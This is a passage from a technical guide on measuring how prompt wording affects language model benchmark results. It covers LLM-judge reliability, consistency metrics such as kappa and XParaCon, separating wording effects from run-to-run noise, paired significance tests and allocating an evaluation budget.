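A judge is a language model too, so its verdicts can depend on how its instructions are worded. Wording also affects human raters. The raters for *Tomayto, Tomahto* were first asked, "Can the second answer be used in place of the first answer?", with the exact criteria in a separate description. They were often confused about the details, and the researchers had more success when they put the criteria in the question.

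The instruction "Is candidate correct?" leaves even more to the judge, such as how much rounding to allow and whether a year is enough when the reference gives a full date. By contrast, the grading prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* explicitly allows 6.69 for 6.7. Two judges given these different instructions could disagree about an answer without either making a mistake.

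Changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the reference answers, can also alter a verdict. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, the InstructGPT judge rejected two answers that exactly matched one of several references. In both cases the matching reference was in the middle of the list, and moving it to the top corrected the verdict without adding any information. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

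A researcher can measure this sensitivity by giving the judge equivalent rewordings of its instructions, like those in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, and counting how many verdicts on the same responses change. Running the original instructions twice shows how many verdicts change without any rewording.

A judge's prompt normally includes the question. If a researcher testing paraphrases inserts each one there, the judge's prompt changes along with the model's, and a different verdict could come from either change. Giving the judge the original question every time avoids this, as long as the paraphrases are equivalent to it. If the template requires an answer in a particular form, such as a number spelled out as a word, the judge's prompt also needs to state that requirement.

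A lenient judge can also hide real changes. If a model answers "six" to one wording and "five" to another, and the judge accepts both, the results won't show the change. When a judge reduces the measured effect of wording, as it did for Hua and colleagues, researchers therefore need to check its false acceptances as well as its false rejections.

### Checking a grader against people

The most direct way to check the grader is to have people mark a sample of the responses and compare their marks with the grader's. The sample should cover all the question wordings and templates, and every common answer form: digits, number words, answers with units, rounded values, lists and full sentences. It should also include both responses that the grader accepted and responses that it rejected. Cai and colleagues checked both kinds in one experiment because rechecking only the rejected responses can't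 show which ones the grader wrongly accepted.

The people marking the sample shouldn't see the grader's verdict or know which model wrote each response. Two people should mark each response independently, since even careful annotators disagree. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, the first two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers (13.6 percent), mostly because the question was ambiguous, required a list or had an answer that depended on the date. On such questions, a grader can't be expected to match people more closely than people match each other.

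Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If a grader accepts none of 50 wrong answers, its true rate of false acceptances could still be as high as about 6 percent. If it accepts none of 300, the upper limit falls to about 1 percent.

The two error rates can then be used to correct a benchmark score. Let s be the share of responses the grader accepts, a the share of wrong answers it accepts, and r the share of right answers it rejects. The estimated accuracy is

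(s − a) / (1 − a − r).

If a grader accepts 70 percent of responses, with a = 5 percent and r = 14 percent, the estimate is about 80 percent. Cai and colleagues use the same formula to correct rewards during training.

The formula assumes that the error rates are the same for all scored responses, which is doubtful when a prompt changes the form of the answers. Suppose a model is always right, and a grader accepts 98 percent of its answers in digits but only 70 percent of its answers in sentences. One template produces 90 percent digits and 10 percent sentences, and another produces 10 percent digits and 90 percent sentences. The grader's errors alone would make measured accuracy 95.2 percent with the first template and 72.8 percent with the second.

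Using one average error rate for both templates gives wrong corrected accuracies. If the human-marked sample has equal numbers of both forms, the grader appears to accept 84 percent of right answers, and the corrected accuracies are 113 percent, which is impossible, and 87 percent. Estimating the rate separately for each form, then weighting it by how often each template produces that form, gives a corrected accuracy of 100 percent for both templates.

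## Scoring accuracy and consistency across phrasings

After a grader marks a model's answers to every phrasing, a researcher has to reduce the marks to a few scores. The same marks can make a model look stable on one score and unstable on another. Suppose a model answers four questions about shapes, each in five phrasings. Phrasing A is the benchmark's original wording, and a mark of 1 means the answer was right.

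| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many sides does a hexagon have? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| How many edges does a cube have? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| How many faces does an octahedron have? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| How many edges does a dodecahedron have? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

### Seven scores from one grid

Faghih and colleagues use seven scores derived from three quantities: N, the number of questions; xᵢ₁, the mark for the original wording of question i; and θᵢ, the share of all phrasings of question i that the model gets right.

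| Score | How to calculate it | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | (1/N) Σ xᵢ₁ | 50% |
| Average accuracy | (1/N) Σ θᵢ | 50% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | share of questions with θᵢ > 1/2 | 50% |
| At-least-one accuracy | share of questions with θᵢ > 0 | 75% |
| All-right accuracy | share of questions with θᵢ = 1 | 25% |
| Mismatch rate | share of questions whose original mark differs from the majority mark | 50% |
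| Mixed sets | share of questions with 0 < θᵢ < 1 | 50% |

The model's accuracy is 50 percent whether it is measured on the original wordings, averaged across all phrasings, or scored by majority vote. But the model answers only a quarter of the questions correctly in every phrasing, and three quarters correctly in at least one.

Faghih and colleagues treat at-least-one accuracy as an estimate of the knowledge a model contains but may fail to retrieve. This is reasonable when the model writes its own answer, because it is unlikely to guess a name or number correctly. It doesn't work for multiple choice, because a model that guesses independently among four options has a 76 percent chance of being right at least once in five phrasings. Adding phrasings can only raise at-least-one accuracy and lower all-right accuracy, so neither is comparable between studies that use different numbers of phrasings.

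The share of mixed sets always equals at-least-one accuracy minus all-right accuracy (75 − 25 = 50 on the grid), so readers can use this relationship to check published results. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues report an at-least-one accuracy of 96.5 percent but two different all-right accuracies, 70.0 and 87.2 percent. The mixed share should therefore be 26.5 or 9.3 percent, but their main results give 15.1 percent. They don't explain the discrepancy, so their all-right figures for that benchmark are uncertain.

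### Flips that cancel out

On the grid, the model loses the cube question, which it gets right in the original wording but wrong in most phrasings, and gains the octahedron question. If G is the share of questions gained and L the share lost, then

change in accuracy = G − L

mismatch rate = G + L.

Both shares are 25 percent here, so accuracy doesn't change although half of the majority marks differ from the original ones.

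GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA show the same effect. The majority vote was not correct for 11.3 percent of the questions that the model had originally answered correctly, and it was correct for 7.2 percent of the others. The smaller rate applies to more questions, because the model had originally answered only 38.3 percent correctly. The losses and gains therefore each come to about 4.4 percent of all questions, and accuracy rose by only 0.1 points.

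The mismatch rate was 13.9 percent, more than the sum of the gains (G) and losses (L), because it also counts changes between a wrong answer and no answer (about 5 percent of the questions). The mismatch rate equals G + L only when there are two possible marks, such as right and wrong.

Flip rates like the 11.3 percent figure can also be based on very few questions. A small Qwen model in reasoning mode failed to repeat its correct answers on 83.3 percent of the SimpleQA questions it had originally answered correctly, but that was only five of six questions.

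### The chance that two phrasings get the same mark

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, proposed a score that doesn't depend on which wording happens to be the original. It is the probability that a model's answers to two phrasings of the same question are either both right or both wrong:

P_C = (1/N) Σ [θᵢ² + (1 − θᵢ)²].

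The hexagon and dodecahedron questions each contribute 1, because all five marks agree. The cube and octahedron questions each contribute 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. The average is 0.76.

This formula includes the chance of drawing the same phrasing twice, which always counts as agreement. If the two phrasings must be different, the cube and octahedron questions each have ten possible pairs, of which four agree. The average is then (1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1) / 4 = 0.70. The difference shrinks with more phrasings, but with only a few per question it is large enough that researchers should state which version they used.

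Srikanth and colleagues use three models, each 80 percent accurate, to illustrate why accuracy alone is not enough. The first gets every phrasing of 80 percent of the problems right and every phrasing of the rest wrong, so its P_C is 1. The second gets four out of five phrasings of every problem right, so its P_C is 0.68. The third falls between the two, as most real models do.

Accuracy also limits how low P_C can go. For a model with accuracy A, the minimum is 1 − 2A(1 − A), which is 0.5 at 50 percent accuracy and 0.905 at 95 percent. A P_C of 0.91 would therefore be a good result for a model with 50 percent accuracy but close to the minimum for one with 95 percent.

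### Correcting agreement for chance

Fleiss' kappa adjusts for this. It was developed for agreement among several raters, and here the phrasings take the place of the raters:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the observed agreement between different phrasings (0.70 on the grid), and Pₑ is the chance agreement, meaning the agreement to expect if the same marks were spread over the questions at random. Half of the marks are right and half are wrong, so Pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and κ = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa corrects only for this kind of chance and cannot separate run-to-run variation from an effect of wording.

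When there are only two choices, many answers will match by chance even if the wording matters, so correcting for chance can lower the measured consistency substantially. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) reports that models' choices matched across pairs of paraphrases 81 percent of the time, but the average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.56.

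Kappa can hide how many questions have mixed marks, meaning correct in some templates and wrong in others. In the human marking by Hua and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini had nearly the same kappa on MATH (0.786) and SimpleQA (0.788), though its marks were identical across all 12 templates for 68 percent of the MATH questions and 88 percent of the SimpleQA questions. A likely reason is that the model gets most SimpleQA questions wrong in any template, which raises the agreement expected by chance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Gemma-2 had a kappa of 0.67, which researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement, but 48 percent of the questions had mixed marks. Kappa is more informative when researchers also report the share of questions with mixed marks.

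### XParaCon

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, measured how much accuracy varies within each phrasing set. The score, XParaCon, is

XParaCon = −log₂ [(1/N) Σ sᵢ],

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of the results for question i. On the grid, the standard deviations are 0, 0.49, 0.49 and 0, with an average of 0.245, so XParaCon is 2.03. Higher scores mean more consistency, and each additional point means that the average standard deviation has halved. A model with no variation at all has no finite score.

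That calculation divides by the number of phrasings. Many programs divide by one less than that number when they calculate a standard deviation, which would give 1.87. Choi doesn't specify which version the study used. With Choi's three phrasings per question, the two versions differ by 0.29.

Choi also uses accuracies rather than single marks. The questions are multiple choice, and each model answers each phrasing eight times, with the options in a different order every time. Choi then takes the standard deviation of the three resulting accuracies. Averaging over the orders reduces the influence of option order, but a model that gets four of the eight orders right in every phrasing will count as perfectly consistent, even though its answer changes with the order.

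XParaCon scores are hard to interpret on their own because they are logarithmic. On the mathematics questions, they ranged from 1.92 for Llama-3.1-8B to 5.16 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correspond to average standard deviations of about 26 and 3 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower than Mistral-7B (2.73), though it was more than twice as accurate. The comparison is partly unfair to Llama because Choi built the benchmark from questions that Llama had answered inconsistently.

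### Comparing whole templates and ranking models

When a researcher applies the same templates to every question, each template has its own accuracy. Hua and colleagues report the standard deviation of these accuracies. *SCORE* (2025), a framework for testing consistency, instead uses their range, from lowest to highest. SCORE uses ten equivalent prompts per question and also reports a consistency rate, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025).

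Suppose the five columns of the grid are templates. In every template, the model answers the hexagon question and exactly one of the cube and octahedron questions correctly, so its accuracy is always 50 percent. The standard deviation and range of accuracy across templates are both zero, but the model gets half of the questions right in some templates and wrong in others. This example is extreme, but *SCORE* also found that a narrow range of accuracies doesn't guarantee consistent answers in real models. If the columns are instead separate paraphrases of each question, their order within each row is arbitrary, so column accuracies mean little.

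A change of template can also change which model comes out ahead. To measure this, Hua and colleagues rank the models under each template and calculate Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of templates:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₖ² / [K(K² − 1)],

where K is the number of models and dₖ is the difference between model k's two ranks. They then average ρ over all the pairs. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 under one template and 2, 1, 3, 4 under another, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.80.

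Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, used a different measure, Kendall's W, which compares all the templates at once:

W = 12 Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)].

Here m is the number of templates, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks, and R̄ is the average of those sums. For the same four models, the sums are 3, 3, 6 and 8, and W is 0.90. They also used Kendall's τ for pairs of templates. When there are no ties, τ is the number of model pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives 0.67 here. One swap between neighbors therefore gives 0.67, 0.80 or 0.90 depending on the measure, so values from studies that use different measures can't be compared.

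Rank correlations depend on the choice of models too. On GPQA-Diamond, Hua and colleagues found an average ρ of 0.50 among four open-weight models and 0.90 after adding three proprietary ones, using the same templates and judge. The added models were probably well ahead of the others, so rewording rarely changed their order relative to the open-weight models. When models are almost equally accurate, a difference of one or two questions can reverse their order, so a low correlation may matter little in practice.

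### Marks and answer values

All of the scores on the grid so far use marks, so they treat every wrong answer as the same result. Suppose these were the model's actual answers:

| Question | Right answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides of a hexagon | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Edges of a cube | 12 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Faces of an octahedron | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
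| Edges of a dodecahedron | 30 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 36 | 60 |

The model gave five different answers to the dodecahedron question, but P_C counts it as perfectly consistent because all five answers received the same mark. A person who asked the question twice would notice the difference. A consistency score based on answer values would count the answers as inconsistent.

*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines such a score by finding, for each question, the share of pairs of different phrasings whose outputs are close enough to count as the same, then averaging those shares over the questions. The shares for the four questions are 1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a stricter score, the share of questions on which the model's predictions are identical in every template. Only the hexagon question meets this condition.

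Consistency can also be measured with the entropy formula from semantic entropy, by asking each phrasing once instead of asking one phrasing many times. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) converts the entropy H into a consistency score of 1 − H / log n, where n is the number of answers. The score is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ. An answer that the program can't parse counts as different from every other answer, so formatting problems lower the score.

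| Score | From marks | From answer values |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two different phrasings | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Agreement when the same phrasing may be drawn twice | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Consistency from entropy | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Average share of the most common result | 80% | 55% |
| Sets with more than one result | 50% | 75% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 50% | 75% |

Voting on answers instead of marks raises majority-vote accuracy because of the cube question. Three of the model's five answers to it are marked wrong, so a vote on marks scores the question as wrong. But the three wrong answers are all different, and the most common answer is 12, which is right. A real system that asks a question several ways and picks the most common answer has no marks to count, so voting on answers better estimates its accuracy.

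Comparing only whether answers are marked right or wrong makes weak models look more consistent than they are, because two different wrong answers get the same mark. Faghih and colleagues measured consistency in mathematics by comparing both the marks and the answers themselves. The chance that two phrasings gave Llama-3 8B different marks was 0.17 on GSM8K and 0.11 on the harder MATH-500, so the model seems more consistent on the harder benchmark. But the chance of different answers rose from 0.29 on GSM8K to 0.45 on MATH-500, where the model got most problems wrong and its wrong answers often differed from each other. For GPT-4.1, which was usually right, the chances on MATH-500 were 0.03 for different marks and 0.05 for different answers.

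Researchers can also compare values on questions that have no right answer.

A high consistency score does not show that a model's answers are accurate. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* reports rates of consistent but wrong answers under paraphrase of 5.3 percent for GPT-5.5 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. According to *SCORE*, if two models are equally accurate, the one that repeats its wrong answers is arguably preferable. That makes sense for someone who needs predictable behavior or wants to find and fix an error, but it may be worse for a user without an answer key, because getting the same answer each time gives them no sign that it is wrong.

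### Choosing a score

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right score depends on who will use it. The table extends their advice to consistency.

| Practical question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How often will a user who asks once get a right answer? | average accuracy |
| Will two users who word a question differently get the same answer? | agreement between answer values |
| On how many questions is the model dependable? | all-right accuracy |
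| Which model is better, and would another template change the order? | average accuracy with a rank correlation |
| How well can a model do in an application with one fixed template? | accuracy with the best template |
| Could rewording a failed question help? | at-least-one accuracy among questions first answered wrongly |

Average accuracy across phrasings predicts the accuracy users will get only if the phrasings resemble what users write. It is still usually a better predictor than accuracy on the benchmark's own wording. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, the models' scores with the original instructions were higher than their estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5 percent of cases.

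If a researcher chooses the best template and reports its accuracy on the same questions, the reported accuracy is too high, because luck often helps a template win. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to test the chosen template on new questions.

For a platform that runs many kinds of task, they propose a combined score:

best accuracy × [1 − (best accuracy − average accuracy)].

On a task that asks for rhyming words, Falcon-7B reached 0.74 with its best template but averaged 0.17, so its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. A model that scored 0.50 with every template would get 0.50. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, uses the same formula. The combined score penalizes a model that depends on finding the right template, but not one whose answers change between templates while its accuracy stays the same. The model in the grid would score 0.50, and so would a model that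 always answered the same two questions correctly.

All-right accuracy is the only score in the table that requires the model to be both correct and consistent, so it suits uses that need dependable answers. It is also the most sensitive to faulty paraphrases and false rejections, so evaluators need to check the failed phrasings before attributing a low score to the model.

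## Separating the effect of wording from chance

Suppose a model answers any question correctly with probability 0.9, however the question is worded, and each answer is independent of the others. If a researcher asks each question in six phrasings, the model will get all six right only 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Almost half of the questions will therefore get a mix of right and wrong answers, even though wording has no effect on this model.

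| Phrasings per question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-right accuracy | 90% | 81% | 73% | 53% | 35% | 12% |

All-right accuracy falls with each added phrasing, so a low score means little until the researcher knows how low it would be by chance.

### Repeating the identical prompt

The simplest control is to also send the identical prompt six times. The model above will score 53 percent on the repeats too, which correctly shows that wording has no effect. If another model scored 53 percent on six phrasings and 80 percent on six repeats, chance would not explain the 27-point difference. The cause could still be a faulty paraphrase or a grader that misreads some answer forms, because repeating the prompt controls only for chance.

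*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for model judges, uses this control in its main measure. It sends one template a second time, unchanged, and subtracts the judge's consistency on the repeat from its consistency across rewordings. A negative result means that rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does. If some phrasings produce steadier answers than others, repeating a randomly chosen phrasing of each question is safer than always repeating the original.

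A model's score can stay nearly the same between runs even when many of its individual answers change. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one family on the first run and 8 on the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18. Researchers who had reworded the prompt between runs could easily have attributed those changes to the wording. No verdicts changed on the 18 matching items without flaws, so run-to-run variation can depend heavily on the question.

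Whether an effect can be distinguished from chance also depends on the model. *Compared to What?* (2026) tests changes to medical prompts, such as a more uncertain or colorful style, against repeats of the same prompt and against ordinary paraphrases. The two models tested had different amounts of run-to-run variation, so an effect of the same size could be clearly beyond chance for one and not for the other. Some style changes had more effect than repetition but no more than paraphrasing.

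*ReJump* (2025) divides the standard deviation of a score across three wordings by its standard deviation across three runs with different random seeds, and treats a ratio near 1 as a sign of robustness. But three values give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so even if wording had no effect and the scores were normally distributed, the ratio would be 2 or more about a fifth of the time.

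### Why temperature zero does not remove chance

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model uses greedy decoding, so researchers often ask each phrasing once at temperature zero and treat the answer as fixed. The same prompt can still produce different answers, as it did for Mistral Small 4 in the notation tests.

Part of the reason is that computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The order can differ between runs because a server usually processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch can change the order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, describes this dependence on the batch as a frequent cause of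 varying output. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the small differences build up through the calculation and can eventually change a token. Everything the model writes after that token can change too.

Engineers can prevent this variation, but doing so can slow the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines whose results don't depend on the batch, and Qwen3-8B then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs. The first version of the routines reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent. Researchers who use a commercial model usually can't choose its routines, so they have to measure the variation instead, and it can be large. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yuan and colleagues that accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of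 up to nine percentage points.

Even repeatable output can be misleading, because greedy decoding hides how close the choice was. Suppose a model gives "12" a probability of 51 percent and "8" 49 percent under one wording of the cube question, and the reverse under another. At temperature zero, it will always be right with the first wording and always wrong with the second, so the wording seems decisive. If the model instead samples from those probabilities, it will be right 51 percent of the time with the first wording and 49 percent with the second. Each result is correct for its setting, so it makes sense to test at the temperature that users will have.

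*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a task where models select genes from experimental data. Each prompt produced very stable selections over repeated runs, but two similar prompts produced different selections, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so a small change in meaning may explain some of the difference.

### Variation between and within questions

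Romanou and colleagues separate questions that are consistently easy or hard for a model from questions whose marks change with the prompt. Let xᵢⱼ be the mark for question i in phrasing j, θᵢ the share of its phrasings that the model gets right, and p the overall accuracy. The distance of a mark from the overall accuracy has two parts:

xᵢⱼ − p = (xᵢⱼ − θᵢ) + (θᵢ − p).

Squaring both sides and averaging over all the marks gives the variance. The product of the two parts drops out, because the distances of a question's marks from their own average add up to zero. For marks of 0 and 1, the result is

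p(1 − p) = (1/N) Σ (θᵢ − p)² + (1/N) Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ).

The first term on the right is variation between questions, and the second is variation within them. For the grid of shape questions, p is 0.5:

| Question | Marks | θᵢ | (θᵢ − p)² | θᵢ(1 − θᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | 11111 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cube | 10010 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Octahedron | 01101 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Dodecahedron | 00000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
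| Average | | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The total variance is 0.13 + 0.12 = 0.25, so 48 percent of it (0.12) lies within questions. Romanou and colleagues call this share brittleness. It was roughly half for most of the open-weight models they tested, and more than about a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Those figures include the effects of typos, added quotation marks and personas as well as paraphrases, so they don't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone.

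With only a few phrasings, this calculation understates the variation within questions, because each question's average is calculated from the same few marks it is compared with. On the grid, multiplying the variation within questions by 5/4 corrects for this, giving 0.15 within questions and 0.10 between them. The share within questions becomes 60 percent, which is one minus the kappa of 0.40 calculated earlier. The correction is small for Brittlebench, which uses about 15 variants of each question.

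### A third term for repeated runs

The variation in a model's answers to a question can come from the wording or from chance. Suppose a model gets the cube question right on 90 percent of runs in one phrasing and 50 percent in another, for an average of 70 percent. The total variance for the question is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The difference between the phrasings contributes 0.04, the square of each phrasing's 0.2 distance from the average. The other 0.17 is run-to-run variation, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5. A researcher who runs each phrasing once cannot separate the two and may attribute all 0.21 to the wording.

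The full split therefore has three terms:

total variance = between questions + between phrasings of a question + between runs of a phrasing.

Romanou and colleagues derive this version but ran each prompt only once. They assume that run-to-run variation was negligible and note that they can't check this, particularly for commercial models. Their prompt component includes any such variation, so they describe that component as an upper bound on the variance due purely to prompt changes.

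Repeats make it possible to estimate all three terms from how often pairs of marks disagree, because the variance is half the rate of disagreement. On the grid, two different phrasings of a question disagree 30 percent of the time, so the variance within questions is 0.15. If the researcher also repeats each prompt and the marks for identical prompts disagree 20 percent of the time, run-to-run variation is 0.10, which leaves 0.05 for wording. Wording then accounts for 20 percent of the total variance, whereas a study with one run per phrasing could have reported 60 percent.

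### Designs that vary more than the wording

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and running each 100 times. Differences between prompts accounted for 36.4 percent of the variance in how original the ideas were, and differences between repeats of the same prompt accounted for 10.6 percent. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4.2 and 33.7 percent. Several of the prompts gave an example, a persona or a way of reasoning, so the 36.4 percent is not an effect of wording alone. The repeats show how much chance variation researchers could mistake for an effect of the prompt or the model if they ran each prompt only once.

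Messing adds judges, temperatures and the combined effects of these factors, and calculates how far each makes an average score uncertain. For one model at one temperature, with no judge, the main terms are

variance of the average score = Q/N + T/V + W/(NV) + C/(NVR).

N is the number of questions, V the number of templates, and R the number of runs of each prompt. Q is the variance between questions, T the variance between the templates' overall accuracies, W the variance from templates that raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others, and C the run-to-run variance.

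Adding questions does not reduce T/V. With a single template, a larger benchmark gives a more precise estimate of accuracy under that template, which may differ from the average over templates. Messing showed this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses. Three language models judged the matches, each with five prompts, and Messing treated the average of all their scores as the true value. An interval calculated from one judge and one prompt should contain that value 95 percent of the time, but with 2,000 matches it did so only 78 percent of the time.

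Messing attributes just 2.7 percent of the variance on MMLU to prompts. This seems low next to the brittleness scores because it describes the average of 200 questions over four templates, three models and eight runs, and most question-by-question changes cancel out in that average. Brittleness is measured on single marks, so changes can't cancel out. The prompts also differ, since Messing reworded only the instructions.

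Messing excluded a fifth template because it did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share attributed to prompts from 2.7 to 70 percent. A single template that changes the form of the answer can therefore account for most of an apparent effect of wording.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) split the variation in answers into differences between paraphrases and differences among answers to the same paraphrase, without marking the answers right or wrong. They collected several answers to each paraphrase, converted them into embeddings and calculated the share of the variation that lay between paraphrases. On a set of trivia questions, with two paraphrases and six answers to each, that share was 34.0 percent for the base version of Llama 2 and 38.0 percent for the chat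 version.

Part of that share is due to chance, because the averages of a few random answers differ even when wording has no effect. Cox and colleagues give the share expected from chance alone as about 1/n, where n is the number of answers per paraphrase. Here that is 16.7 percent. With six paraphrases and two answers to each, the shares rose to 52.8 and 53.5 percent, but the share expected from chance rose to 50 percent.

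They conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording, though their formula may exaggerate the difference. The formula includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which sets the share to 50 percent whenever all the answers to a question are identical. If the published figures are averages over questions, a model that often gives identical answers will look more sensitive to wording.

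### Testing a difference

A researcher comparing two wordings asks the same questions in both, so a paired test is appropriate. McNemar's test uses only the questions that the model answers correctly under one wording and incorrectly under the other. If wording has no overall effect, these answers are as likely to change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example comparing two methods on 20 items, and the same comparison works for two wordings. Both methods are right on 7 items and both are wrong on 4. Only the second is right on 8 items, and only the first is right on 1. The second method's accuracy is therefore higher by (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points. The methods disagree on nine items, and nine tosses of a fair coin split 8 to 1 or more unevenly about 3.9 percent of the time, so chance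 alone would rarely produce this result.

Pairing can make a test much more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers two models with about 50 percent accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, their scores would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. With pairing and averaging over repeated runs, 2 to 4 points would be enough.

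McNemar's test detects only a net change in accuracy. If a rewording turns 20 wrong answers right and 20 right answers wrong, the test shows no effect, although 40 marks changed. To test whether rewording changes individual marks, a researcher can ask each question twice in the original wording and once in a new one, then compare the marks for the repeat and the rewording with the first mark. Suppose the mark changes only with the rewording for 30 questions and only with the repeat for 12. A fair coin would split 42 tosses at least that unevenly about 0.8 percent of the time, so the rewording probably has an effect beyond chance.

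These tests assume that the questions are independent, but phrasings of the same question are not independent of each other. Treating the grid's 20 marks as independent gives a standard error, the typical error of an estimate, of 11 points for the accuracy of 50 percent. A better method is to resample whole questions. The researcher draws four questions at random from the grid, allowing repeats, and keeps all five marks for each. One draw might be hexagon, hexagon, cube and dodecahedron, with an accuracy of (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0)/4 = 60 percent. The spread of the accuracies over thousands of draws gives a standard error of 18 points. A real study needs far more than four questions.

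Romanou and colleagues resampled their six benchmarks instead of the questions. Their intervals therefore show how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks, and six is a small number to resample.

Researchers who test many models and wordings also need to correct for the number of tests. If wording has no effect, 20 tests at the 5 percent threshold will produce one false finding on average.

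### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a researcher can collect 1,200 responses and wants to know a model's average accuracy over templates. The table uses the variances estimated above (0.10 between questions, 0.05 for wording and 0.10 between runs) and assumes that the templates' overall accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 template, 1,200 questions, 1 run | 2.5 points |
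| 1 template, 400 questions, 3 runs | 2.9 points |
| 3 templates, the same 400 questions, 1 run | 2.3 points |
| 10 templates, the same 120 questions, 1 run | 3.2 points |
| 10 templates, a different 120 questions for each, 1 run | 1.6 points |

The last design is best because it covers many questions and many templates without requiring the researcher to ask every question in every template.

PromptEval, the method in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), also avoids testing every combination of question and template. It estimates how the model would do on the untested combinations using item response theory, which test designers developed to estimate how hard questions are and how able students are. On MMLU, it estimated the spread of accuracy over 100 templates with the compute of one to four ordinary evaluations. It is useful for estimating how low accuracy falls with a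 bad template. It is less useful for finding which questions the model gets right with some templates and wrong with others, because most of the scores on individual questions are predictions.

A newer method, from *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), addresses a related problem but doesn't replace PromptEval. It divides a budget between questions and repeats, but not phrasings. The main example runs each of 880 coding tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time. How often the two runs disagree shows how much chance could be affecting the score. This method gave narrower intervals than random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6 percent. The intervals cover a fixed set of tasks and planned runs, so they don't include uncertainty about new questions or other wordings.

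Messing uses a small pilot study to estimate the variances, then calculates what to add to reduce the error most. On MMLU, the best plan was to add questions until all 200 in the pool were used, and then add templates. A plan that ran every prompt three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error.

Wang, by contrast, recommends averaging over repeats. The advice differs because Wang compares two models on the same questions, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. Most of the remaining variation is between runs. The same is true when comparing two wordings of the same questions, so repeats are more useful for measuring an effect of wording than for measuring overall accuracy.

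New phrasings can also help detect wrong answers better than repeats do. Cox and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer from GPT-3.5 had a higher uncertainty score than a right one. With 12 responses per trivia question, the figure was 83.5 percent for one phrasing asked 12 times, 87.4 percent for four phrasings asked three times each, and 86.4 percent for six asked twice each.

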